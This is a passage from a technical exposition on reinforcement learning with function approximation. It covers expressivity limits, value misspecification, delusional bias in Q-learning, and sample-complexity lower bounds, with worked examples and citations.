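| exchange variables | (x, y) = (y, x) | no | no, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | yes |

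Small assumptions can change such a table. The last column applies when the update can reverse the sign of part of the memory. An earlier theorem showed that Gated DeltaNet cannot tell odd from even without this ability, but it assumed exact arithmetic. The 2026 paper constructs a version that can do so without sign reversal by exploiting how the computer rounds numbers.

The paper also tested Gemini, Claude and GPT models on tasks from all four levels. They handled the first two levels well, did worse on the other two as the sequences grew longer, and scored close to zero on the hardest problems. These scores do not establish what the models can express. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that a transformer gains expressive power when it writes out intermediate steps, because the results of its last layers then return to the first layer as input. A transformer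 can also avoid tracking altogether when it can look up the answer in its context.

Keiblinger (2025), in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, expects software agents to run into these limits on long assignments, and conjectures that after some critical time a fully parallel network no longer combines its inputs correctly. Keiblinger also trains a recurrent model on recorded programming activity and finds that its prediction error falls as the training sequences get longer. This fits the conjecture, but the experiment does not measure an agent's return.

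An architecture that fails on the hardest tasks may still track everything a particular task requires. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the belief state. At each step, Bayes' rule moves probability from each state to its successors, then multiplies the result by the likelihood of the new observation. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. If every state has exactly one successor and no two states share one, moving the probabilities only reorders them. A memory with a linear update can then reproduce the logarithms exactly, using one number per state.

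If several states can lead to the same one, their probabilities have to be added, and the logarithm of a sum is not linear, so a linear memory cannot reproduce the belief in general. But when unexpected transitions have a small probability of order ε, Zhao and colleagues construct a linear memory that misidentifies the state with a frequency of order ε log(1/ε). No filter, linear or not, achieves a better rate. The difference between linear and nonlinear memories can matter when there is more hidden randomness. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* that linear recurrent networks can track the state of computer code less well than nonlinear ones when some actions are not fully visible.

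### Universal approximation

Neural networks are *universal approximators*. A network with a single, wide enough hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. One might therefore object to all these examples that an engineer who uses a neural network never has to worry about Π.

The width in this theorem depends on the accuracy required. *GoalRank* (2025), a paper on ranking systems, gives a version for policies in which, for any chosen error ε, there is some width at which a network comes within ε of the optimal policy. An engineer usually starts with a network that fits the available memory and time, and the theorem guarantees nothing about that network. In the task with binary digits, a sufficient width exists for every H, but as H grows, the network soon becomes too large for any computer to store. Similar theorems for transformers often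 assume unlimited precision and inputs of bounded length, as Lu and colleagues note, so they do not contradict the limits on state tracking.

An approximation rate is more useful than a bare guarantee because an engineer can compare it with τ. *Expressivity and Statistical Trade-offs in Diffusion Policy Learning* (2026) gives a rate for diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually transforming random noise. If K limits how sharply the transformation can vary, the best policy in the class falls short of the optimal return by an amount of order 1/K, so doubling K roughly halves the bound on this gap.

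No width can make up for a missing input, either. Wang and Yang (2026), in *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training*, separate the two faults for an agent that imitates an expert. Let h be the full history, z the part of it that the policy receives, and a the expert's action. The policy's loss is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's action probabilities and its own, which is 0 when they agree. It splits exactly into two parts:

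loss = I(a; h | z) + E[KL(p(a|z) ‖ π(a|z))]

The first part is the information about the expert's action that the history contains and the input omits. The second measures how far the policy is from the best possible use of its input. Wang and Yang point out that a larger policy network can reduce only the second.

In the four rooms, either fault can produce the same loss. The table gives the lowest loss and the highest return for three memoryless agents that imitate an expert who always acts correctly.

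| Input | Policy class | Loss from missing information | Loss from the policy class | Highest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both features | linear | 0 | 0.69 | 1/16 |
| first feature only | any network | 0.69 | 0 | 1/16 |
| both features | network with two hidden units | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agents in the first two rows can do no better than guess at random in every room, and an engineer could not tell them apart from their returns alone. A larger network would fix the problem for the agent that sees both features, but not for the one that sees only the first.

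### Linear policies that walk

A small policy class is often enough. Around 2017, researchers commonly used neural networks to control simulated walkers, hoppers and humanoids in the physics simulator MuJoCo, whose locomotion tasks were standard benchmarks. In 2017, Rajeswaran and colleagues trained *linear* policies on these tasks, in which each motor command is a weighted sum of the robot's positions and velocities. According to *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (2020), these policies reached benchmark performance, so the tasks did not require a neural network.

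Rajeswaran and colleagues used a form of policy gradient. In 2018, Mania, Guy and Recht showed in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* that an even simpler method could find good linear policies. The method changes the weights at random, runs the robot, and moves the weights in the directions that gave higher returns. On the locomotion benchmarks, it learned from as few trials as the best methods of the time and used at most a fifteenth of the computation of its fastest competitor. Results varied widely between runs that differed only in their random numbers, so a single failed run would have been poor evidence that no good linear policy existed.

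These results are compatible with the lower bounds for other tasks, because whether a class contains an acceptable policy depends on the task. The complexity of the dynamics does not determine how complicated a good policy must be. The binary-digit task had simple dynamics but no simple good policy. A humanoid has many joints, but the benchmark mainly requires it to move forward without falling, and some linear feedback rule does that well enough.

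*A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which reports the same experiments, suggests that high scores on these benchmarks may depend more on exploiting the simulator's approximations than on learning a reasonable way to walk. If so, a linear policy was acceptable for the problem as described, but the scores are little evidence that one would be acceptable for a physical robot.

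## Wrong values and missing policies are different faults

In one of Dong and colleagues' tasks, the network was large enough to express the optimal policy but not the optimal value function. Most learning theorists would call this network's class of functions misspecified, whatever policies it can express. They start from *realizability*, the assumption that the class F contains the true value function, and measure any departure from it by the *value error*

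ε = inf over f in F of max over s and a of |f(s,a) − Q*(s,a)|

ε is the distance from Q* to the closest function in the class. When ε is above zero, the fault is *value misspecification*. It can occur even when the problem is not misspecified, and its size is a poor guide to whether the problem is misspecified.

### Value error and the choice of action

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions whose true values are 1.0 and 0.9, and τ is 0.95. If the only function in F gives the estimates 100 and 3, ε is 99, but a greedy agent takes the first action and receives 1.0. If the only function gives 0.94 and 0.96, ε is 0.06, but the agent takes the second action and receives 0.9, which is below τ. Only the second problem is misspecified, although the first has a value error more than a thousand times as large.

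Adding an adjustable weight w to the second class makes its estimates 0.94w and 0.96w. The most accurate fit is still w = 1, which leads to the wrong action. Any negative w leads to the right one, because 0.94w is then greater than 0.96w. Π therefore contains the best policy and the problem is no longer misspecified, but an agent that looks for the most accurate values will not find that policy.

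### How much a greedy policy can lose

A small enough value error does guarantee that the problem is not misspecified. Suppose Q̂ is within ε of Q* everywhere. In some state s, let a be the action with the highest Q̂ and a* the truly best action. Then

Q*(s,a) ≥ Q̂(s,a) − ε ≥ Q̂(s,a*) − ε ≥ Q*(s,a*) − 2ε

The outer steps hold because the estimates are within ε of the truth, and the middle one holds because the agent prefers a. A greedy agent therefore loses at most 2ε at each step. With discounting, as for merged states that share a good action, its total loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ). By the same inequalities, if the best action in every state has a value more than 2ε above every other action's, the greedy policy is exactly optimal.

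In the one-step example, the bound is 0.12 and the actual loss is 0.1. If the agent faces the same choice at every step with γ = 0.9, the true action values are 10 and 9.9. Estimates of 9.94 and 9.96 are again wrong by 0.06, and an agent that follows them earns 9 instead of 10, a loss of 1 where the bound is 1.2.

If 2ε/(1−γ) is at most J* − τ, some greedy policy in Π is acceptable. If it is larger, the bound is inconclusive. An agent cannot measure ε because it does not know Q*. Many algorithms are instead designed to reduce the *Bellman error*, the difference between an estimate and the value that the Bellman equation computes from the other estimates. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (2018), cite a bound of the same form, twice the largest Bellman error divided by 1 − γ, but consider it too loose to be of much practical use.

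### Good behaviour from bad values

*Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) identifies problems in which standard algorithms learn to act optimally despite very large errors in their value estimates. The simplest case is a *bandit*, a task in which the agent makes a single choice and then starts again. The true values of the two actions are 20 and 3. The agent models them as 3w and w, and fits w by least squares. Data on the first action alone gives w = 20/3, or about 6.7, and data on the second alone gives w = 3. Any mixture gives a value in between, so w is always positive and the first action always has the higher estimate.

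If the true values are 20 and 18, w lies between 6.7 and 18, and the agent again always prefers the first action. Yet even the best fit is wrong by 8.5, more than four times the difference between the two actions' values, so the argument about 2ε would guarantee nothing here.

If the values are instead 18 and 20, w lies between 6 and 20, and the agent always prefers the worse action. A negative w would make it choose the better action, so the good policy is in Π, but no mixture of data produces a negative w.

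Banerjee and Gopalan's general condition is that the fitted function must give the best action the highest value for every possible mixture of data. For a linear function with d weights, it is enough to check the fits that match d of the actions exactly, because every least-squares fit is a weighted average of these. If the condition holds with some margin for noise, the agent's total shortfall over T choices grows no faster than √T, so the average shortfall per choice goes to zero. This growth rate does not depend on the value error. They prove the result for an agent that picks a random action with probability 1/√t at choice t and otherwise acts greedily, and for LinUCB, an algorithm that favours actions with uncertain estimates.

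This need not contradict earlier theorems, which show that any algorithm can suffer a shortfall proportional to T when the value error is above zero. Those theorems concern the worst problem with a given value error, and that problem may resemble the bandit with values of 18 and 20.

In a bandit, the agent can still choose the best action when its value estimates are far off, because only their order matters. A task with several steps is harder, because the agent adds the estimated value of the next state to the immediate reward. Banerjee and Gopalan study tasks of fixed length, in which the agent fits the values for the last step first and works backwards. They require that whenever the estimates for the next step favour the right actions, the fit for the current step does so too, in every state. Given this condition, a margin for noise and enough data from a fixed exploring policy, the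 learned policy is optimal with high probability.

The condition can fail in their two-step example. Suppose one first action earns 1 and leads to a state where the best reward is 1, while the other earns 0 and leads to a state where the best reward is 3. The second action is better because its total reward is 3 rather than 2. Each later state also has an action that earns 0, so the four later rewards average 1. The function class can represent these rewards only as a point at a fixed distance from the point where all four equal 1. The true distance is about 2.45. If the class allows only a distance of 1, the estimates of the two best later rewards are 1 and about 1.8. The agent still acts correctly in both later states, but it chooses the wrong first action because it compares 1 + 1 with 0 + 1.8. To choose the right one, it needs a class that allows a distance above 1.22.

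### Errors in states the agent rarely visits

The value error ε is a maximum over all states, including those that a good agent hardly ever enters. A *locally bounded* error is instead an average over the states that a policy visits. Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020), in *PC-PG*, use such an average for agents that merge similar states. For each group of merged state–action pairs, let e be the largest difference in their rewards or transition probabilities. Algorithms with a global guarantee lose up to max e/(1−γ)². For the PC-PG algorithm, the loss relative to any chosen policy is at most

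2 × (average of e over the states that policy visits)/(1−γ)³

plus a term that shrinks with more data. The average uses the worst action in each state.

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no return exceeds 10. Suppose e is 0.5 in one small part of the task and 0 elsewhere, and the best policy spends a thousandth of its discounted time in that part. The global bound is 50, which is useless, while the local bound is 1. But if e is 0.005 everywhere, the global bound is 0.5 and the local bound is 10. The local bound is better only when the errors are concentrated in states that good policies rarely visit.

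PC-PG is a policy-gradient method, and it was unclear whether value-based methods could be equally robust. Li and Yang (2023), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that modified value-based and model-based algorithms can tolerate locally bounded errors. If the average error is at most ζ, the total shortfall over K episodes is of order √K + Kζ, multiplied by a polynomial in the episode length and the complexity of the function class. Averaged over episodes, the first term becomes negligible as K grows, but the second leaves a possible loss proportional to ζ that more data does not remove. They also give a version that does not require ζ as an input.

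However, Li and Yang require the average error to be small under *every* policy. A policy that heads straight for the bad corner and stays there has a large average error, so their guarantee would be weak in that task even if the best policy avoids the corner.

### What aliasing does to value estimates

Aliasing can remove good policies from Π, and it can also make value estimates much less accurate than the best the function class allows. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023), in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, study how well a learner can estimate the value of one fixed policy from recorded data. The *approximation factor* is the error of the learner's estimate divided by the error of the best function in the class. They let the amount of data go to infinity, so the factor measures error that more data cannot reduce.

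If the data cover every state and the learner can tell the states apart, the best achievable factor is 1, because the learner can work out the true values and then pick the closest function in its class. If the learner sees only features and several states share them, the best factor it can guarantee rises to 2/(1−γ) when error is measured as the largest error over all states. This is 20 at γ = 0.9.

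Two two-state processes show why. In both, the first state leads to the second, the second leads to itself, and the learner cannot tell them apart. The recorded data contain the first state 99% of the time. In process X, each state gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99 and otherwise 0. In process Y, the first state always gives 1 and the second always gives 0. The learner sees the same data from both processes, with a reward of 1 in 99% of the records. With a discount factor of 0.9, both states in X are worth 0.99/(1−0.9) = 9.9, so the learner must answer 9.9 to match the best function, which has no error. In Y, the states are worth 1 and 0, so the best single estimate is 0.5, with an error of 0.5. An answer of 9.9 in Y has an error of 9.9, 19.8 times as large.

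If the data leave out some states, the factor can grow without limit even when the learner can tell states apart. These results concern prediction rather than choosing actions, so a large factor does not by itself imply a bad policy. The estimates may still be in the right order, as Banerjee and Gopalan's examples show.

### A good policy that Q-learning misses

Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier describe a small task in which Q-learning settles on a worse policy than the best one its function class can express. The task has four states in a row, and the agent starts in state 1. Going on takes it to the next state, and going on from state 4 earns 2 and ends the episode. Stopping in states 2 to 4 earns nothing and ends the episode. Stopping in state 1 earns 0.3, then moves the agent to state 4 with probability 0.1 and otherwise ends the episode. Rewards are not discounted. An agent that always goes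 on earns 2, so J* = 2.

The agent's estimates depend on two weights, w₁ and w₂.

| State | Estimate for stopping | Estimate for going on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | w₂ | 0.8w₁ |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8w₁ |
| 3 | 0 | −w₁ |
| 4 | w₂ | −w₁ |

A greedy agent continues in state 2 only if w₁ is positive, and in state 3 only if w₁ is negative, so it cannot walk the whole row. Its best policy is to stop in state 1 and continue if it lands in state 4, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. The weights −2 and 0.5 express this policy. The problem is misspecified at τ = 1 but not at τ = 0.4.

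If the agent explores both actions equally often, Q-learning settles at about w₁ = −0.235 and w₂ = 0.279. In state 4, the agent then estimates 0.279 for stopping and 0.235 for going on, so it stops and earns only 0.3. At τ = 0.4, the agent fails even though Π contains an acceptable policy.

The trouble comes from the update for going on in state 2. Its target is the highest estimate in state 3. When w₁ = −2, the target is 2 and the current estimate is −1.6, so the update raises w₁. This lowers the estimates for going on in states 3 and 4, even though the target was high only because those estimates were high. A value of 2 in state 2 requires the agent to go on in both state 2 and state 3, which no expressible policy does. Lu and colleagues call this error *delusional bias*.

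Leaving out that one update fixes the example. With the same exploration, the weights then settle at about −0.43 and 0.29. The agent goes on in state 4 and earns 0.5, even though its estimate of that action's value is 0.43 instead of 2.

More data does not remove delusional bias, because the impossible targets keep recurring. A larger network removes it only if it can express every combination of actions that the targets assume. Any function class of fixed, finite capacity has some combinations it cannot express, although a particular task may not need them. In another of Lu and colleagues' examples, because of the bias, an agent trained with γ = 0 gets a better undiscounted return than one trained with γ = 1.

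### Keeping the values consistent

Lu and colleagues' remedy is to store several values for each state–action pair, each with the set of weights for which it is valid. In the example, the value of 2 for going on in state 3 is valid only for negative w₁, but going on in state 2 requires positive w₁. No weights satisfy both conditions, so the algorithm never passes the value of 2 back to state 2. Once the values converge, the agent picks the set of weights with the highest value at the start. Lu and colleagues prove that this finds the best policy in Π if the algorithm stores its values in a table.

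The experiments used small grids with random features. The standard methods learned policies that earned no return in 9 of 10 trials on a 4 × 4 grid and in all 10 trials on a 5 × 5 grid. The consistent methods found policies with returns close to the global optimum, so the features could represent good policies.

The algorithm needs a lot of computation because it has to keep many sets of weights and repeatedly check whether any weights satisfy a list of action choices. For a linear formula, this check means solving a system of linear inequalities, but for neural networks it is NP-hard. The number of sets grows polynomially with the number of states, but the exponent grows with the capacity of the function class. For a grid with 16 states, four actions and four features, the worst-case bound on the computation in one iteration contains a factor of 96⁸, or about 7 × 10¹⁵.

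Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020), who also set out the four-state example, replace the exact check with a penalty in *ConQUR*. When a target assumes a particular action in the next state, the penalty discourages the network from giving any other action there a higher value. Adding a penalty of one fixed strength improved deep Q-learning in 11 of 19 Atari games. Using the best strength for each game raised this to 16, but choosing the strength after seeing the scores favours the penalty.

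Su and colleagues' full method also keeps several candidate networks with different assumed actions. They took networks that others had trained on 59 games, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer. Scores rose by 189% on average, though much of this came from very large gains in a few games. Since the features stayed the same, the improvement shows that the original networks had missed better policies that their last layer could express. Extra training could also explain part of the improvement, so they compared their method with an equal number of networks retrained without the penalty. Their method was at least 10% better in 16 games, 1–10% better in 19, within 1% in 16, and more than 1% worse in 8. This suggests that delusional bias occurs in practice but that its effect is often small.

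### The worst policy from accurate values

Delusional bias arises when an algorithm computes one estimate from another, a practice called *bootstrapping*. But an agent can miss a good policy even without bootstrapping. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, consider an agent that measures the exact return of its current policy, fits a value function to the states it visits, and then acts greedily on the fitted values.

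In the example, the agent chooses once between two paths. The left path goes through B and then D and earns 0 in total, while the right path goes through C and then E and earns 2. Every function in the class gives B and E the same value, and C and D the same value.

| State | True value | Estimate after going right | Estimate after going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, first on the left | 0 | 3 | 0 |
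| C, first on the right | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| D, second on the left | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| E, second on the right | 3 | 3 | 0 |

An agent that goes right learns the correct values of C and E. But B now appears to be worth 3, more than C, so the agent switches to the left. There it learns the correct values of B and D, and C appears to be worth −1. From then on the agent always goes left and earns 0. The better policy is in Π, since any function that values C above B expresses it. The agent's values are exact in every state it visits. The errors that mislead it are in states its current policy does not reach, so a small average error under that policy does not guarantee good behaviour.

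### Searching for policies directly

Kalyanakrishnan and Stone (2011), in *Characterizing Reinforcement Learning Methods through Parameterized Learning Problems*, made an early systematic comparison of value-based learning and policy search. They varied how much of the state the agent could observe and how well its features could represent values, and found that neither approach was best in every setting.

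Policy search avoids delusional bias because it compares the returns of policies that the agent can follow. In the four-state example, the best soft-max policy that uses the same formulas as preferences earns about 0.51, slightly more than the best greedy policy, because it can go on with some probability in both state 2 and state 3. Policy gradient can still stop at a local optimum or fail to discover rewards in states it seldom visits.

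PC-PG addresses the second weakness. It keeps a collection of its earlier policies, called a *policy cover*, and starts new practice runs from the states they visit. It also adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. To improve its policy, it fits a linear function to action values estimated from complete runs, without bootstrapping. It still relies on a value function, and its guarantee depends on how accurately the fitted values carry over from the policy cover to the states that a good policy visits. Agarwal and colleagues call the error there the *transfer error*. Young and Sutton's agent has a large transfer error when it goes left, because its estimate for C is wrong by 3.

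Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a task in which going left at the start earns ½. Going right leads into a large binary tree of states, whose features may be arbitrarily misleading but do not overlap with those on the left. PC-PG provably finds a policy that earns nearly ½ or more. A bootstrapping algorithm may overestimate the value of the tree and pass that estimate back to the start. Existing theory does not guarantee that Q-learning succeeds here, though Agarwal and colleagues do not prove that it fails. PC-PG's guarantee is also limited, because the algorithm may miss a better policy inside the tree.

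Policy search is robust, but it needs more data because each new policy requires fresh runs. Li and Yang report that the best policy-based algorithm they compare with needs a number of samples proportional to 1/x³ to come within x of its target, while value-based and model-based algorithms need a number proportional to 1/x². Halving x therefore takes eight times as many samples with the policy-based algorithm, compared with four times as many for the others. Li and Yang's modified algorithms keep the 1/x² rate while tolerating locally bounded errors, but their proof does not extend to ordinary Q-learning.

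## Impossible to express or merely hard to learn

Gathering more samples helps only if Π contains a better policy than the one the agent already has. Let πₙ be the policy an agent has learned after n episodes. Its shortfall from the best full-state return is the sum of two parts:

J* − J(πₙ) = [J* − sup over π in Π of J(π)] + [sup over π in Π of J(π) − J(πₙ)]

The first bracket is the approximation gap, and the second is the *learning shortfall*. Only the learning shortfall can shrink with more data, better exploration or a better optimiser.

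In the corridor of three identical-looking cells, an agent that goes right with probability 0.95 has a return of −44.2, which is 41.2 less than the −3 of an agent that can tell the cells apart. A policy-gradient method could remove 32.5 of this shortfall by lowering the probability to 0.59. The remaining 8.7 is approximation gap. But if the agent can only choose between probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the whole 41.2 is approximation gap, because −44.2 is already the best return it can get.

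### A lock with twenty steps

Suppose an agent presses left or right at each of 20 steps. One sequence of presses opens a lock and earns a reward of 1, and every other sequence earns 0. A policy with one setting per step can express the sequence that opens the lock, so the approximation gap is zero and the problem is not misspecified for any τ up to 1.

There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences. An agent that presses at random needs that many episodes on average, and one that never repeats a sequence needs about half as many. Every episode earns 0 until the agent succeeds, so the reward doesn't indicate which presses were right. Random search has a 61% chance of opening the lock within a million episodes and a 99.99% chance within ten million. In the corridor, a memoryless agent still cannot exceed −11.66 after ten million episodes.

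The engineer could make the lock much quicker to learn by allowing only two policies, "always left" and "always right", since two episodes would be enough to try both. But if the correct sequence contains both left and right presses, the approximation gap is 1 and the problem is misspecified.

The amount of data needed also depends on what the agent observes. Suppose that a wrong press sends the agent onto a separate track it cannot leave, and that it recognises any state it has seen before. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an *optimistic* agent, one that assumes any untried action in a state might lead to the reward, then opens the lock quickly. The lock has 39 states, one at the start and two at each later step, so it has 78 state–action pairs. Every failed episode tries at least one new pair, so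 the agent fails at most 77 times.

This method stops working if the agent never sees the same observation twice. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe locks in which each hidden state produces a random observation from an enormous set. The agent then cannot recognize a state it has visited before or tell when it left the correct path, and the number of episodes it needs again grows exponentially with the number of steps.

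### Good features do not make learning cheap

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that learning can still require exponentially many episodes when the features are good. Their basic task is a binary tree with H levels, in which one state at the bottom earns 1 and all others earn 0. A single feature, +1 for left and −1 for right, with one weight per level, can express an optimal policy. The agent still needs on the order of 2^H episodes to find the reward, even if it knows the tree's structure in advance.

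One might object that this policy is linear only because most choices in the tree make no difference. The main theorem for policies therefore adds two conditions that usually make learning easier:

- **A margin.** With features and weights of length 1, the linear rule scores the best action above the other by at least a fixed amount in every state.
- **An optimality gap.** In every state, the best action's value exceeds the other's by at least 1/(2 min{H, d}), where d is the number of features.

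Even so, any algorithm that comes within ¼ of the best return with probability 0.9 needs on the order of min(2^H, 2^d) episodes in the worst case. The construction begins with rewards that make the same action best in every state, then raises the reward at one bottom state to 1. The other action is then best in at most one state at each level. The feature vectors are points on a sphere, placed so that a hyperplane can separate any one of them from the rest, which lets a linear rule pick out the exceptional state. The number of points that fit grows exponentially with d, so d only has to grow in proportion to H.

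When H = 1, the same problem is linear classification, which needs only a polynomial number of examples. An agent that can watch an expert also needs only polynomially many, and one demonstration is enough for it to open the 20-step lock. An agent that learns from reward alone is not told which of the exponentially many states matter.

Du and colleagues prove a similar bound for value-based learning when a linear formula predicts every policy's action values to within δ. The bound is min{|S|, 2^H, exp(dδ²/16)} episodes, up to a constant. Here each state has its own feature vector, and any two vectors are nearly perpendicular. If the weights equal the rewarding state's vector, the formula gives about 1 for that state and almost 0 for the others.

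Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, object that such features are accurate without being informative, since an engineer can choose them without knowing where the reward is. They analyse a single choice among N actions, one of which earns 1 while the rest earn 0. If d features predict every reward to within ε, the features can be completely uninformative when

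ε√d ≥ √(8 ln N)

For a million actions and an error of 0.1, about 11,000 features satisfy this condition, and the agent still has to try the actions one by one. With d features and an error of ε, an agent can find an action within ¼ of the best in at most 3d ln(1 + 1/(dε²)) trials, provided ε√d is at most 1/100. For 10 features and an error of 0.003, this is about 280 trials, however many actions there are. So few features can predict this accurately only if they contain information about where the reward is.

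Du and colleagues argue that their hard cases are not contrived, because almost any random choice of features produces one in the binary tree, though engineers rarely pick features at random. Together, the two papers suggest that low prediction error is a poor measure of a representation with thousands of features.

### Exact values can also be expensive to learn

Wen and Van Roy proved in 2013 that an agent can learn an optimal policy from polynomially many episodes if the prediction error is exactly zero and both transitions and rewards are deterministic. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, show that this guarantee can fail with a little randomness. In their setting, Q* is exactly linear in d known features, so the value error is zero and some greedy policy in Π is optimal. Even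 though the agent can query a simulator about any state and action, it needs at least min(e^Ω(d), Ω(2^H)) queries in the worst case, where Ω hides constants.

In the construction, one action is best in every state where the choice matters, but it is hidden among a huge number of others. One version has about e^((d−1)/128) actions, or 485 million when d is 2,561. The best action gives its full value immediately and leads to states with no further reward. Choosing wrongly at the start lowers the expected total reward by at least 0.25. Any other new action leads deeper into a tree, where the only clue is a random reward at the last step, and that clue is exponentially faint. The agent must therefore either try a large share of the actions or repeat the final measurement exponentially many times.

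Weisz and colleagues also give a least-squares method that always works. It needs on the order of H⁵d^(H+1)/δ² queries to come within δ of the optimum, ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 10 features, H = 5 steps and δ = 0.1, this is about 3 × 10¹¹ queries.

Because the clue is faint, one possible way out is to require that the best action be clearly better than the others in every state. According to Du and colleagues, this assumption makes learning efficient when the agent has a simulator. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly Realizable MDP with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) proves that the assumption is not enough when the agent has to start every episode from the beginning. In the paper's construction, every suboptimal action is worse than the best one by at least 1/24, but the agent still needs exponentially many episodes.

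### Learning from a fixed record

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent receives a set of recorded steps and cannot collect more. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) show that such an agent may be unable to make even a single choice between two actions.

At the start, the safe action leads to a state with a known reward. The risky action leads to one of many intermediate states, and from there either to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step or to one that gives no reward. The recorded data also include intermediate states that the agent can never reach. These unreachable states lead either to the state with no reward or to another state, Z, whose reward is not in the data. The task has two versions. The returns below use γ = 0.9.

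| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that the agent can reach | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of the rewarding state from a reachable one | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from an unreachable one | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Intermediate records that lead to the rewarding state | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Intermediate records that lead to Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Return of the safe action | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Return of the risky action | 2.03 | 4.05 |

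The overall frequencies are the same in both versions, so the agent cannot use them to tell which action is better. It can learn more only when the same intermediate state appears in several records, which rarely happens if there are many such states. Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs on the order of S^(1/3) records, where S is the number of states. For a trillion states, S^(1/3) is 10,000.

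None of the usual explanations for this difficulty applies. The function class has only two members, and one of them is the exact value function of every policy. The data cover the task well, since no policy visits any state–action pair at any step more than 16 times as often as it appears in the data. An agent that could act for itself would need to try the risky action only about 50 times and count the successes to choose correctly about 97% of the time.

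Data on unreachable states causes part of the difficulty, but removing it does not solve the problem. In a second theorem, all the data comes from policies run in the task itself, and the number of records needed is still either polynomial in S or exponential in the coverage constant or in 1/(1−γ).

### Competing with the best policy in the class

Most of these results assume that Π or the value class contains an optimal solution. *Agnostic* reinforcement learning drops the assumption. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent must return a policy π̂ with

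J(π̂) ≥ max over π in Π of J(π) − ε

This condition limits the learning shortfall to ε but does not limit the approximation gap. An agent that earns −11.66 in the corridor meets the condition perfectly, even though the problem is misspecified at τ = −5.

Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, study how many episodes an agent needs to find a policy whose return is within ε of the best in a class Π. With A actions, H steps and S states, the agent can try every policy in Π, learn about every state–action pair separately, or act at random and estimate each policy's return from the episodes whose actions match that policy's. The most efficient of these three approaches needs about min{|Π|, HSA, A^H}/ε² episodes. For some policy classes, no algorithm does much better, even with a simulator.

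Other classes are far easier because their policies rarely disagree. Suppose there are 20 steps with 1,000 possible states each, and every policy in Π takes action 0 everywhere except in one state, a different state for each policy. Π contains 20,000 policies. But in any deterministic environment, they all follow the same path until one of them reaches its special state and branches off, so the policies can reach at most 21 different state–action pairs at any step.

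Jia and colleagues call this number the *spanning capacity* of Π, written C(Π). It is the largest number of state–action pairs that policies in Π can reach at a single step, in whichever deterministic environment makes the number largest. For the 20-step lock, where Π contains every sequence of presses, the capacity is 2²⁰. With a simulator, the number of queries needed lies between about

C(Π)/ε² × log(1/δ) and H·C(Π)/ε² × log(|Π|/δ)

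so the capacity largely determines the cost. The upper limit comes from an older algorithm called TrajectoryTree, which *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts to this setting. The algorithm samples one next state for each action that a policy in Π could take, and so builds a small deterministic copy of the task. Each copy gives an estimate of every policy's return at once, and the algorithm averages these estimates over many copies.

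Without a simulator, a small capacity does not guarantee efficient learning. Jia and colleagues construct a task with an enormous number of locks, one of which the agent faces at random in each episode. A simulator would let the agent return to the same lock, but without one it almost never sees a lock twice. For one class with a capacity of roughly 2^(√H log H), the agent needs on the order of 2^H episodes, up to constants in the exponents. The required accuracy also becomes stricter as H grows.

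Learning becomes tractable again if Π also has what Jia and colleagues call the *sunflower* property. This requires a small core of policies such that every policy in Π behaves like one of them until it reaches one of a few special states. The agent can then collect data with the core policies and reuse it to evaluate all the others, treating the special states separately. Many common policy classes do not qualify. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that even linear policies have an exponentially large spanning capacity.

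The capacity describes the worst environment for a given Π, but a particular environment may be much easier. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore ask whether an agent with more control over where it starts can take advantage of an easier environment. Their hard cases are again locks whose observations hardly ever repeat.

| What the agent may do | What the theorem assumes | Episodes or queries needed |
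|---|---|---|
| query a simulator about any observation and action | Π contains an optimal policy and every one-step improvement of its policies | exponential in H |
| start from a distribution that covers all the states | nothing about Π | exponential in H |
| start from such a distribution and return to any observation it has seen | each observation belongs to exactly one of a small number of hidden states | polynomial |

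The two lower bounds apply to deterministic algorithms that return a policy from Π. In the first row, states on the wrong track have vastly more possible observations than states on the right track, so an observation picked at random is almost certainly from the wrong track, and querying it gives no useful information.

In the second row, the agent starts on the right track a quarter of the time, on a decoy track a quarter of the time, and on the wrong track half the time. The correct sequence of presses earns 1 on the right track and 0 on the decoy, while the wrong track gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The correct sequence therefore averages ½, as does every other sequence, so the agent can't learn from these episodes which one is correct.

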